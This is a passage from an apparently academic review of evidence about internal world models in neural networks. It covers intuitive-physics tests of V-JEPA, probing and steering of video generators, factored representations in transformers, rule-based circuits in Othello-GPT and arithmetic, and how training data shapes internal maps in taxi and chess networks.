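Maar and colleagues discuss another sceptical argument, the claim by Kambhampati and colleagues (2024) that a system can't be doing principled reasoning if it spends the same time on every token. A fixed amount of computation limits how far a model can look ahead within one step, but it doesn't rule out short plans, as the rhymes show. The chess network Leela also computes each move in a single pass.

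Mitchell's question about how well a model adapts to novel situations is harder to answer. Training text contains many sentences about the capital of France and the legs of spiders, so successful edits to such facts are weak evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar cases. The experiments with meanings defined only in the prompt are a better test, and so far their results support the sceptics.

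## Physical prediction in networks trained on video

A network trained on video gets images of falling objects, where a language model gets descriptions, but the images come without labels for the objects or their speeds. Suppose such a network has to continue a video of a robot vacuum driving behind a sofa. The continuation can look realistic even if the vacuum never comes out. If the vacuum comes out at the right time and place, the forecast is correct, but the network may have copied a similar training video. There would be better evidence of an internal model if researchers could find the vacuum's speed in the network's activations and make the vacuum come out earlier or later by changing it.

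### Possible and impossible events

Psychologists test what infants expect by showing them a possible and an impossible event and measuring how long they look at each. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) adapted this test for V-JEPA, a network developed at Meta. During training, an encoder $f$ turns a video with large blocks missing into vectors. A predictor $p$ then estimates the vectors that a second encoder $g$, a slowly updated copy of $f$, produces for the missing blocks. This is latent prediction, because the network predicts encodings rather than pixels.

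For the test, the network receives $C$ frames of a video $V$ and predicts the encodings of the next $M$. Its error at time $t$, which Garrido and colleagues call surprise, is

$$S_t = \lVert\, p(f(V_{t:t+C})) - g(V_{t:t+C+M}) \,\rVert_1 ,$$

where only the part of $g$'s output for the later $M$ frames counts. The videos come in pairs that differ in one event. In one video, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen and reappears, and in the other it never does. The network passes if its average error is higher on the impossible video, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

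V-JEPA was correct on 98 per cent of pairs in IntPhys, a set of simulated scenes. It scored 66 per cent on GRASP, which covers more physical principles, and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. Untrained copies of the network scored close to 50 per cent overall but did better on some tests, averaging 58 per cent on GRASP's test of whether objects fall without support.

Possible events can also produce a high prediction error, for example when a new object enters the picture. In the IntPhys videos about object permanence, the average error was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones. Comparing matched pairs cancels most of the error that comes from possible but unpredictable events. Judging videos one at a time is harder, so for that task Garrido and colleagues used the largest error in each video instead of the average. V-JEPA then misclassified 19 to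 30 per cent of videos, depending on the property, compared with 24 to 38 per cent for people. Both did worse when the impossible event happened behind a screen.

The researchers chose the number of context frames that gave each network its best score on each property, which inflates all the scores somewhat. When they used the same number of frames throughout, V-JEPA's scores dropped only a little.

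### What V-JEPA misses

A smaller version of V-JEPA scored 84 to 86 per cent on each of the three IntPhys properties: objects continue to exist when hidden, move along continuous paths and keep their shape. On GRASP, it scored 98 per cent for support, 75 per cent for gravity and 62 per cent for inertia. It did not do significantly better than untrained networks on colour constancy, solidity (objects can't pass through each other) or collisions.

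Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions between objects may be too rare in the training videos. V-JEPA also processes only three or four seconds at a time, which explains some failures on InfLevel-lab. The right answers in that benchmark's gravity and solidity tests depend on remembering an earlier clip, which shows, for example, whether a container has a bottom. When the researchers relabelled the videos as if every container were ordinary, V-JEPA's scores rose, but so did those of untrained networks, so the new scores are weak evidence that memory was the only problem.

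### Encodings or pixels

VideoMAEv2 also learns by filling in missing parts of videos, but it predicts pixels. In the same test, it scored only slightly above untrained networks. So did two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, although that comparison is less direct. The language models have no video prediction error to measure, so the researchers asked them which of two videos broke the laws of physics. Gemini refused to choose in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, which counted as errors. Both language models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

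Predicting encodings may favour object structure because the encoder can leave out details that are hard to predict. A network that predicts pixels is penalised for every error in the texture of a carpet or the flicker of leaves, even though it can't predict most of this detail. V-JEPA's encoder can instead keep whatever helps to predict other parts of the video, and objects help because they persist and move smoothly. But the encoder may also discard something that matters, which might be why V-JEPA did poorly on colour, though nobody has tested that explanation.

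Garrido and colleagues also varied which parts of the video they hid during training. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered the IntPhys score by only about five points, so the details of the task seem to matter less than predicting encodings. The content of the videos mattered more than which parts were hidden. A network trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored above 70 per cent on every IntPhys property, while one trained only on short clips of hand movements and simple actions scored near chance.

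The comparison with VideoMAEv2 is not controlled, because the two networks also had different training data. In addition, the test measures VideoMAEv2's prediction error in pixels. If a small ball vanishes, few pixels change, and errors in the background may hide the difference even if the network represents the ball.

Later work with probes suggests that this is part of the explanation. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, trained linear probes to separate possible from impossible IntPhys videos. In V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, probe accuracy jumped from near chance to 85–95 per cent about a third of the way through the layers. The largest version of VideoMAEv2 showed a similar jump, but smaller versions did not reliably show one. Training a network to predict pixels can therefore produce the information needed to tell the videos apart,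 but the network may need to be larger.

Researchers disagree about whether video generators encode physical plausibility better than V-JEPA models do. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) report in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* that probes on the generator WAN-1.3B were 81 per cent accurate on IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71 per cent for a version of V-JEPA 2. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, found V-JEPA ahead of a different generator on newer benchmarks. Esmati and colleagues averaged over all layers, which disadvantages a network whose early layers contain almost none of the information. The ranking is therefore unsettled, and the case for training networks to predict encodings rests mainly on the test of surprise, which needs no training on labelled examples.

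### Generators outside their training range

Most current video generators are diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove it step by step until a video remains, usually working on a compressed version of the frames. Kang, Yue and colleagues (*How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, 2024) trained such models from scratch on simulated videos of balls that moved at constant speed, collided or fell along a parabola. The models received the first three frames, which are enough to work out each ball's speed, and produced the rest.

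Within the training range of speeds and sizes, the forecasts were nearly perfect. For constant motion, a network with 310 million parameters had an average velocity error of 0.012, compared with 0.010 when the researchers measured the true videos in the same way. Outside that range, the error rose to 0.427. Neither more data nor a larger network reliably reduced this error. A medium-sized network had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 after training on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos, respectively.

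When the training videos contained only very slow and very fast balls, the network's predictions tended to show a medium-speed ball speeding up or slowing down until it resembled one of the two groups. When the gap between the slow and fast speeds was narrower, the network predicted the missing speeds correctly. In another experiment, the training balls were all fast but moved in both directions, and the predictions sometimes showed a slow ball reversing direction after the first frames. This never happened when all the training balls moved the same way.

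Kang and colleagues conclude that the generator imitates the closest training case. Velocity alone can't determine which case is closest, because a slow ball moving right is more similar in velocity to a fast ball moving right than to one moving left. They therefore tested which features the network matches. In all 1,400 test cases, a network trained on red balls and blue squares turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in the first generated frames. Every training video had shown an object keeping its shape, but the network had not learned this as a general rule. Further tests found that the network was most likely to preserve colour, followed by size, velocity and then shape.

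The generators did better when only the combination of objects was new. Kang and colleagues built scenes from a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which gives 70 combinations, and kept ten for testing. When a generator was trained on six combinations, people judged 67 per cent of its test videos physically implausible. This fell to 18 per cent with 30 combinations and 10 per cent with 60, though the amount of training data also grew with the number of combinations. For a smaller network trained on the same 60 combinations, the figure was 24 per cent. Larger networks and more varied training data therefore help a generator recombine familiar events, whereas larger networks and more data did not reliably help it with speeds beyond the training range.

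These experiments show that a network can forecast correctly within its training range without learning a general law of motion, as the orbit experiment also suggested. The networks may still have encoded velocity, because Kang and colleagues looked only at the videos, and the taxi network had an accurate map even though it made illegal turns.

### Later and larger generators

Kang and colleagues' generators had at most 456 million parameters, while some later open models have 14 billion. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) review benchmarks of larger systems from 2025 and 2026 and find that the videos consistently look plausible but fail under closer inspection. Larger systems produce more realistic pictures but still make physical errors. Some benchmarks rank commercial generators above open ones, while others have mixed rankings.

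It is harder to tell whether video generators trained on internet videos extrapolate better than Kang and colleagues' networks, because nobody can specify a speed or a combination of objects that the internet videos never contained. Text prompts also complicate the comparison. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) notes that a generated apple may fall because of the physical scene or simply because the prompt described the fall.

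### Speed, mass and gravity in the activations

Kneifl and colleagues looked for physical quantities inside three open video generators with 5 to 14 billion parameters. They simulated a rolling ball, two colliding balls and a ball thrown under varying gravity, with 200 videos of each. They added noise to each video, ran one denoising step with the generator, and trained linear probes on the activations around the ball. As a control, they trained the same kind of probes on the generator's input. The table gives the $R^2$ for activations, with the $R^2$ for the input in brackets, when signal and noise were equally strong.

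| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of rolling ball | 0.98 (0.84) | 0.98 (0.85) | 0.91 (0.78) |
| Mass of rolling ball | 0.96 (0.28) | 0.90 (0.36) | 0.94 (0.57) |
| Gravity on thrown ball | 0.92 (0.27) | 0.90 (0.21) | 0.61 (0.30) |

The result for speed is the least informative, because a probe could read most of the information about speed from the input. The result for mass is less impressive than it looks, because all the balls had the same density. Their mass therefore depended only on their size, and the probe may have read only the size.

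The best evidence that the networks compute something physical is that probes could recover gravity, which is visible only in how the ball's motion changes over time. Probes read it from the activations for a single moment with an $R^2$ of 0.41 to 0.81, compared with 0.07 to 0.12 for the noise-free compressed video at that moment. The networks must have combined information from several moments and stored the result near the ball.

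The probes also worked in new scenes, such as ones with a different floor, a can instead of a ball, or five balls instead of two. After the researchers adjusted each probe's scale and offset on ten videos, the median $R^2$ was about 0.9 for Wan and CogVideoX but only 0.3 for Open-Sora. Without the adjustment, the median over all three was 0.16. The direction that encodes a quantity thus seems to stay the same across scenes in two of the networks, while the scale changes.

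Esmati and colleagues tested three other generators on Kang and colleagues' falling balls. Probes recovered the starting position almost perfectly and the starting velocity with an $R^2$ of at least 0.88. Kang and colleagues' own generators may not have encoded velocity, since they were different networks with different training. In both probing studies, the networks received a noisy version of the complete video, so the probes show that the networks can measure recorded motion, which is easier than forecasting it.

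### Editing the motion

Joseph and colleagues tried to change the direction of motion that V-JEPA 2 encodes for a simulated ball. Editing along one probe's direction left the encoded angle more than 80 degrees from the intended one. Editing along dozens of directions together reduced the error to less than half a degree. However, they measured the angle with probes, so the experiment doesn't show that V-JEPA 2's own predictions would change.

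They also suppressed attention between nearby patches and moments in the layers where direction first becomes readable. The $R^2$ for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy at distinguishing possible from impossible events fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Recognition of objects in still images hardly changed. Representing direction and distinguishing possible from impossible events therefore depend on the same local comparisons, although the probes for them use almost entirely different parts of the activations.

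To change the generated video, Kneifl and colleagues selected 52 random starting points from which a ball rolled left, then pushed the activations towards "right" during the first quarter of the noise removal. The ball rolled right in 45 per cent of Wan's videos, 35 per cent of CogVideoX's and 31 per cent of Open-Sora's. Pushing towards "left" never made it roll right. Prompting for a ball that rolls right was less effective than the edit in all three networks.

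The edit was fairly crude. Even when it pushed towards "left", where the ball was already going, only 33 to 77 per cent of the videos still showed a ball clearly rolling left. It also added a different vector at every place and moment in the video, so it may have worked by marking where the ball should appear rather than by changing a single variable for its direction. Adding the same vector everywhere had no useful effect.

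The neutral prompt also allowed the ball to leave on either side, so changing its direction doesn't test whether the network uses an encoded velocity to calculate where the ball goes next. Changing gravity would be a better test, since a stronger pull should bend the path by a predictable amount. But Kneifl and colleagues could not find a usable edit for any quantity other than direction, so it remains unknown whether these generators use the gravity they encode.

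## One model or many parts

A robot vacuum may have to track both its own position and the cat's. Saying that it does this "in parts" can mean several things. It may store information about the room separately from information about the cat. Different components of its network, such as particular neurons, may do different jobs. What it has learned may consist of many local rules rather than one consistent model. The part that predicts where a left turn leads may be separate from the part that selects the turn. A network can have any one of these properties without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

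### Tracking independent parts of the world

Suppose the vacuum is in the bedroom or the hall, and the cat is asleep or awake. The probabilities of the four combinations add up to one, so three numbers are enough to specify a belief about them. If the cat's state is independent of the vacuum's location, two numbers are enough: the probability that the vacuum is in the bedroom and the probability that the cat is asleep. The probability of any combination is then the probability of that location multiplied by the probability of that cat state.

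The saving grows quickly with the number of parts. If the world consists of $N$ independent factors and factor $n$ has $d_n$ states, the joint and factored representations need

$$\prod_{n=1}^{N} d_n - 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{N} (d_n - 1)$$

dimensions. The factored representation tracks each factor in its own subspace, at right angles to the others.

*Transformers learn factored representations* describes an experiment with five hidden processes running side by side, each with a three-dimensional state. Three of them were versions of Mess3. At every step each process produced a symbol, and the researchers combined the five symbols into one of $3^3 \times 4^2 = 432$ possible tokens. The token numbers did not show that there were five processes. A joint representation of the beliefs needs $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while a factored one needs $5 \times 2 = 10$.

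The researchers trained a four-layer transformer on these tokens and measured how many dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in its activations. The number fell from about 100 before training and settled at 11. By the same measure, a factored representation would need 10 dimensions and a joint one 135. A linear map could recover the belief geometry of each process. When the researchers varied one process's symbols and held the others fixed, the activations moved mainly in two dimensions, and the planes for different processes were nearly at right angles to each other. Even the vectors for the input tokens had only about 12 significant dimensions, which is what five separately encoded symbols would need.

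This transformer's residual stream had only 120 numbers, too few for the joint representation, so the transformer may have factored the representation because it lacked room. The paper reports similar results for a residual stream of 480 numbers, which is better evidence because that stream had more than enough room for the joint representation.

To test whether transformers factor even when it makes their predictions worse, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes the factors dependent on each other. Suppose a token gives the room and the cat's state correctly half the time and is random otherwise, and all four combinations are equally likely beforehand. After the token for "bedroom, asleep", that combination has a probability of 0.625 and the others have 0.125 each. The bedroom and a sleeping cat then each have a probability of 0.75, but multiplying the two gives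 only 0.56. The product is too low because a token that is right about the room is probably right about the cat too, and separate beliefs about each don't capture this.

The transformers' activations shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, whatever the share of random tokens. They stayed there when that share was low, but when it was higher they later spread into more dimensions, and the predictions improved. The paper concludes that transformers have a built-in preference for factoring, but a simpler explanation may be enough. Training often picks up the largest gains first, and in the example the two separate beliefs already capture about five sixths of the information in the token. The experiment shows that factoring comes early, but not whether the architecture or the size of the gain is responsible.

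The data also made factoring easy. Each process's belief corresponded exactly to the odds of its next symbol. When the processes are independent, the log probability of a token is the sum of the log probabilities of its five symbols, so an output layer that adds contributions works well with separate subspaces. In ordinary text, the factors are unknown and rarely as independent.

Nayebi approaches modularity from an agent's competence. Suppose an agent's tests fall into blocks, with some about the dock and others about the cat, and let $p_i$ be the share of tests in block $i$. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the agent's memory merges two histories that call for opposite bets on a test from that block, at odds of at least 75 to 25. If $\bar\delta$ is the agent's average regret over all the tests, then

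$$q_i \le \frac{3\,\bar{\delta}}{p_i} .$$

An agent with an average regret of 0.01 can merge such histories at most 6 per cent of the time in a block that makes up half of the tests. The limit rises to 60 per cent in a block that makes up a twentieth of the tests, so the result provides little information about rarely tested knowledge.

Nayebi calls this informational modularity. It requires the memory to keep each block's distinctions, but not to keep them in separate places. A vacuum that numbered the four combinations of room and cat from 1 to 4 and stored only that number would satisfy the bound. A 242-dimensional joint representation would also satisfy it. Nayebi's discussion lists modular specialisation among the features to expect in capable systems, but the proof doesn't establish physically separate modules.

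### Components with separate jobs

Some components of language models specialise. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced how Llama-3-8B and three other models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced each component's activations in turn with those from a different problem and measured how the answer changed. In Llama-3-8B, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the small networks in the second half of the layers produced the answer. The components they identified accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on problems it could solve. About 200 neurons in each of those later layers, or 1.5 per cent, were enough.

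The specialisation is partial. Only about 45 per cent of the important neurons for each of the four operations were unique to that operation. A neuron that matters for subtraction may also be used outside arithmetic, as an addition feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku was.

Mixture-of-experts models are more visibly divided. In some of their layers, engineers replace the single small network with several, called experts, and a learned router sends each token to a few of them. Each expert has its own weights, but nobody assigns it a subject or skill. It might handle arithmetic, or an assortment of tokens that have little in common. Having separate weights doesn't show that experts do different jobs, so researchers would still have to remove an expert and see which abilities suffer.

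Abilities can also develop at different times. Beckmann and colleagues followed a small taxi network through training and found that it learned the legal moves and the direction of the goal before it could locate itself precisely. The directions representing intersections inside the network encoded the legal moves before they reliably distinguished one intersection from another, so the network apparently grouped intersections by their exits first and separated those with the same exits later. Separate mechanisms for legality, direction and location could explain this order, but the evidence comes from a single training run, and one mechanism could also learn coarse distinctions before fine ones.

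### Local rules that compute a board

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found evidence that Othello-GPT works out the board using many independent rules, each confined to a small part of it. The board probes had not shown how the model does this. When the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one rule in the first two layers shifts the encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent's colour. The rule applies regardless of whose discs are on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct the result.

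Other neurons recognise patterns that make a move legal, such as a particular diagonal of discs. Othello has 1,036 of these patterns, and neurons in three of the later layers recognised 75 per cent of them almost perfectly. Some neurons mainly track how many moves the players have made, which is useful because corners are hardly ever legal early in the game. Lin and colleagues present their work as an interim report and can't rule out that the network also contains a compact algorithm.

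*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes a more systematic search. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but did much worse when they removed the neurons instead.

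They then tested individual rules by switching off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move to a given square legal. On the 48 squares away from the centre, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of positions with that pattern, compared with 8 per cent of positions where another pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore do what their trees describe, but in most positions something else also supported the move. Some of the remaining computation doesn't fit short rules.

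The same paper tested whether the network keeps several copies of the board. The researchers trained probes on the residual stream after layer 5, erased the directions those probes had found, and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4 per cent to 33 per cent, no better than guessing among three options. So the network has a single linear encoding of the board at that point, although many rules contribute to it.

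### Whether local rules can add up to a model

It may seem that a heap of local rules can't amount to a real model of the game. A reader's comment on Lin and colleagues' analysis points out that any fast parallel computation looks like this from close up. The comment's example is a circuit that adds two binary numbers $a$ and $b$ in a fixed number of steps. The hard part is to know whether a 1 carries into position $i$. It does if both numbers have a 1 at some lower position $j$ and at least one of them has a 1 at every position in between:

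$$c_i = \bigvee_{j<i} \Big( a_j \wedge b_j \wedge \bigwedge_{j<k<i} (a_k \vee b_k) \Big) ,$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". Each term is a simple check on a few digits. Somebody who inspected the components one at a time would find a long list of checks and nothing that resembled the method children learn at school, yet the circuit is always right.

Othello-GPT's architecture helps explain why it works this way. Working out the board by replaying the game takes up to 60 steps in order, and the network has only eight layers. It also can't start from the board it computed for the previous move, because that board exists only in later layers, where the early layers of the next calculation can't use it. Rules that are probably right, followed by corrections, may be close to the best this architecture allows.

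Local rules can therefore compute a true state representation if they cover the possible cases and their results are combined in one place. Othello-GPT's rules nearly meet these conditions, since the resulting board is nearly always right and the network uses it. Mitchell accurately describes the network as a collection of local rules, but that description concerns how the network computes the board, so it is not evidence against a state representation.

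The rules do limit what the network could do in new situations. A rule about A4, B4 and C4 is useless on any other row, so the network needs separate neurons for what a person would see as the same pattern. The Sokoban agent's rules were local too, but it could apply each one at every square, even on a much larger board. How well a network handles new situations depends less on whether its rules are local than on whether it can reuse them.

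### Arithmetic without a single method

Nikankin and colleagues found a similar collection of rules in arithmetic. When Llama-3-8B computes 226 − 68, one neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, for example when the first number is even. Each slightly raises the score of the correct answer, 158, and together they make it the most probable.

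The researchers could match 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a rule of this kind. They then switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. On problems to which the rule applied, accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other problems. It didn't fall to zero because several unrelated rules support each answer. On average, more of these neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave the correct answer slightly less support.

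Pythia-6.9B's developers published copies of the model from different stages of training. In the earliest copy that could do arithmetic well, after 23,000 of 143,000 training steps, crude rules already accounted for most of its arithmetic. Further training gradually refined this collection of rules rather than replacing it with a proper algorithm.

This is a weaker kind of model than Othello-GPT's. The Othello rules jointly produce a board that the network uses for every move, while the arithmetic rules seem to produce only the answer to the current problem. Tokenization may be partly responsible, because Llama-3-8B receives every number up to 1,000 as one token, without the separate digits that column addition needs. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model with single-digit tokens might work differently. The models studied date from 2021 to 2024, so these results don't show how current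 models calculate.

### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that ordinary training tends to produce such patchworks. They call a representation fractured if the network stores one concept in several disconnected pieces, such as separate mechanisms for counting bricks and counting apples. They call it entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. In an image generator, for example, changing the hair colour might also change the trees in the background.

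Kumar and colleagues' main evidence is a picture of a skull. The network that draws it takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's behaviour on every possible input. Drawing each neuron's activations as a picture also shows how the network produces the skull. The skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations, choosing the parents of each. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent.

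The two networks draw identical-looking skulls in very different ways. In the bred network, the images produced by the neurons are symmetrical from the early layers on, and changing a single weight may open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the left and right sides match only at the output, and changing a weight distorts the whole face. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of learning. The skull's ancestors in Picbreeder were symmetrical long before they resembled a face, and later images inherited the symmetry. They also cite a 2011 experiment that used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reach fixed target images. It produced larger networks than Picbreeder's visitors had, so pursuing a fixed target may matter more than using gradient descent.

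The evidence cited from language models includes the rules found in Othello-GPT and in arithmetic, as well as inconsistent behaviour. For example, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but answered 10 every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake.

The skull is weak evidence about language models, because the trained network had only one picture to learn and nothing in its training rewarded it for treating the two sides alike. A language model encounters addition in countless contexts, and one shared mechanism may be the most efficient way to handle them all. Kumar and colleagues accept that enough examples might unify a representation, though they don't know when that would happen. They also argue that GPT-4 may still be fractured inside despite its good behaviour, just as the skull network is fractured despite producing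 a picture that looks perfect. They could be right, but if good behaviour doesn't count against the hypothesis, only tests inside networks can settle it. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) draws the same distinction in formal terms: two representations can be equivalent on ordinary data and still disagree once somebody intervenes.

Studies of networks' internals have produced mixed results. *Transformers learn factored representations* presents its findings as a reason for optimism, and they are good evidence against the strongest form of the hypothesis. Ordinary gradient descent on a fixed target produced separate representations of five independent processes, which is the opposite of entanglement. But the experiment didn't test whether a network stores one concept several times. Its data also covered all five processes well, whereas Kumar and colleagues expect the worst fractures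 where examples are scarce. Othello-GPT represents a single board but has separate rules for the same pattern on different squares, so it is partly unified and partly fractured. In Claude models, swapping one concept for another changed the answers to some kinds of question but not others.

Freeborn offers a criterion from the philosophy of science, by which a hypothesis is unified if evidence for one part also supports the others. One could test a network similarly by training it to add more accurately in physics problems and checking whether it also improves at adding prices. Other researchers are trying to produce unified representations directly. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes an additional training loss that encourages activation patterns as regular as those in the Picbreeder networks.

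### Knowing the moves and choosing one

There is little direct evidence on whether networks separate prediction from the choice of action when engineers have not built in that separation. A relatively clear case is the taxi network, which still made legal moves without its goal compass but rarely reached distant goals. Removing two random directions instead had almost no effect, so the damage was specific to the compass.

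Beckmann and colleagues also measured how much the encoded position and the compass each contribute to the choice of move. The direction for the current intersection gave legal moves much higher scores than illegal ones, but it hardly favoured the legal moves that led towards the goal over the others. The compass accounted for 95 per cent of the preference for moves towards the goal. Another direction in the activations controlled how directly the taxi drove. The network had learned from random walks, so its successful rides were on average 3.7 times as long as the shortest route. An edit along this direction reduced the average to 1.3 times, while the share of rides that ended at the goal fell only from 95 to 89 per cent. The taxi continued to follow the streets when the researchers changed where it went or how directly it drove.

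This separates knowledge of what is possible from a preference among the possibilities, which is not quite the same as separating the prediction of an action's result from the choice of action. The two mechanisms also aren't independent, because the direction to the goal depends on where the taxi is. The network learned to predict the next move in recorded rides, not to choose moves for a reward, so its "choice" is itself a prediction.

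The Sokoban agent did learn from reward, and its predictions seem less separate from its choice of actions. The same weights encode how boxes move and extend the agent's plan, so researchers could hardly remove the predictions without disrupting how the agent chooses actions.

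## How training data and prediction targets change the internal model

Kumar and colleagues expect a network's representations to be most fractured where training examples are scarce. Researchers can test ideas like this by training networks on different data about the same world, or on the same data with different prediction targets, and comparing their internal representations. Few of these comparisons change only one thing, so other differences in training may also affect the results.

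### Random games and expert games

Li and colleagues trained one Othello-GPT on 20 million random games and another on about 112,000 championship games. The championship-trained network's most probable move was illegal in 5.17 per cent of positions, compared with 0.01 per cent for the network trained on random games. At each network's best layer, nonlinear probes misclassified 9.4 per cent of squares for the championship-trained network and 1.7 per cent for the other. The random set was nearly 180 times as large, so size alone could explain these differences.

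The result reverses when the numbers of games are equal. Yuan and Søgaard trained GPT-2 separately on 20,000 championship games and 20,000 random ones, then had it produce two consecutive moves in new games from the same source. The error rate was 34.7 per cent for championship games and 70.8 per cent for random ones. Strong players keep returning to similar positions, so a network can predict their games fairly well after learning only those positions.

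Vafa and colleagues tested both kinds of network in unfamiliar positions by replacing some of their moves with random legal ones. When they replaced 1 per cent of moves, the network trained on championship games produced valid games 66 per cent of the time. At that rate, a 60-move game has only a 45 per cent chance of containing any replaced move, so a single replacement was apparently enough to make most of the affected games invalid. When they replaced 10 per cent, only 5 per cent of its games were valid. The network trained on random games stayed at 97 per cent or above, even with half of its moves replaced.

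These networks also differed in the number of training games, but there is another reason to expect expert games to teach the rules badly. A network trained to predict moves learns how often each move follows each position. In random play, every legal move is equally likely and every illegal move has a probability of zero, so the frequencies show exactly which moves are legal. In expert play, terrible moves also have a probability near zero. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) points out that a network trained on such games can't tell illegal moves from bad ones. The network also never sees the positions that bad moves lead to. Similarly, if an expert steers a robot vacuum and never drives it behind the sofa, a network trained on the recordings can learn that nobody turns in there, but not whether there is a wall, a gap or a staircase.

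Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess networks, combining six sets of games with four training targets. They then wrote an opponent that tries to provoke illegal moves by always playing the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. The opponent succeeded in 97 per cent of games against a network trained on 10 million random games, but in fewer than 40 per cent against one trained on 16 million human games from Lichess. Both networks had made legal moves at least 99.75 per cent of the time in ordinary tests.

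Training on human games seems to have taught the rules better, but each of these test games began with an opening from the network's own training data. When Balogh and Jelasity began with 60 random legal moves instead, the opponent succeeded in 86 per cent of games against the Lichess network. This is still no worse than the result for random training games, but the way the test works may partly explain that. A network trained on random games spreads its probability over all the legal moves, so a small error can make an illegal move the most probable. A network trained on human games often gives most of its probability to a few good moves, so it would take a larger error for an illegal move to rank first.

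Training on more games made the networks more reliable, whether or not the games were random. Karvonen's chess network was trained on 16 million Lichess games, and probes of the network correctly identified the contents of nearly every square. Players on Lichess vary widely in strength, so their games contain many bad moves and odd positions. Human games can therefore produce an accurate state representation if they are numerous and varied enough.

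### Three kinds of taxi route

The Manhattan networks provide a better comparison. Vafa and colleagues trained them on shortest routes, noisy versions of those routes, or random walks, and Beckmann and colleagues measured each network's internal map. In the table, an intersection counts as readable if the researchers could identify it from the activations at least 90 per cent of the time. The next column shows how often a probe correctly predicted where a legal move would lead, for intersections the probe had not seen in training. The compass error is how far the taxi strayed from a direction the researchers set by editing the network. The last column gives the share of rides that succeeded despite heavy detours.

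| Training routes | Layers × width | Training tokens | Readable intersections | Streets predicted | Compass error | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12 × 768 | 0.12 billion per pass | 12.7% | 23.5% | 25.8° | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest | 48 × 1,600 | 8.4 billion | 17.1% | 12.2% | 23.2° | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 48 × 1,600 | 4.7 billion | 99.6% | 89.2% | 18.1° | 63.1% |

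The network trained on shortest routes was much smaller than the others and had far less data, so the first row proves little. The other two networks were the same size. The one trained on noisy routes processed more tokens in total, but it made five passes over 1.7 billion tokens, while the other network made a single pass over 4.7 billion. More varied data might explain the gap, regardless of route type.

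Another experiment by Beckmann and colleagues makes this unlikely. They trained a narrower network on random walks, and after 30,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, 95.1 per cent of intersections were already readable. The noisy routes contained only slightly less data than that, so the kind of route seems to account for most of the difference.

Still, the 12.7 per cent figure understates the quality of the map learned from shortest routes. In a separate test on the same network, Beckmann and colleagues' method, which compares activations with each intersection's average, identified the taxi's position correctly 53.9 per cent of the time, while a linear probe did so 92.3 per cent of the time. The network thus encodes the taxi's position on familiar streets, but not as one clear direction per intersection. Edits along the probe's directions controlled the next move in 20.5 per cent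 of cases, compared with 35.5 per cent for edits along the averages.

All three networks learned a usable sense of direction. A taxi on a shortest route nearly always heads towards its goal, so direction alone predicts many of its moves. Shortest routes also contain no wrong turns, so they give no examples of recovering from one. A few forced detours put the taxi somewhere that no taxi with the same origin and destination would have been in training. Random walks contain many wrong turns and loops, so they cover many more combinations of position and destination, though they also have gaps, such as long rides that are still far from the goal.

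### Many tasks in one world

Training on more kinds of task can also cover a world more fully. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) describes transformers trained on geometric tasks about cities on a map. In a network trained only on angles, the activations first grouped nearby cities together, then took on the shape of the map as the network's answers improved. Representations varied among networks trained on different single tasks, but were more regular and more alike among networks trained on several tasks. Networks could not learn one task, called "crossing", alone, but could learn it together with others. A likely reason is that a single task can be solved with a distorted or partial map, while fewer distortions are compatible with several tasks at once.

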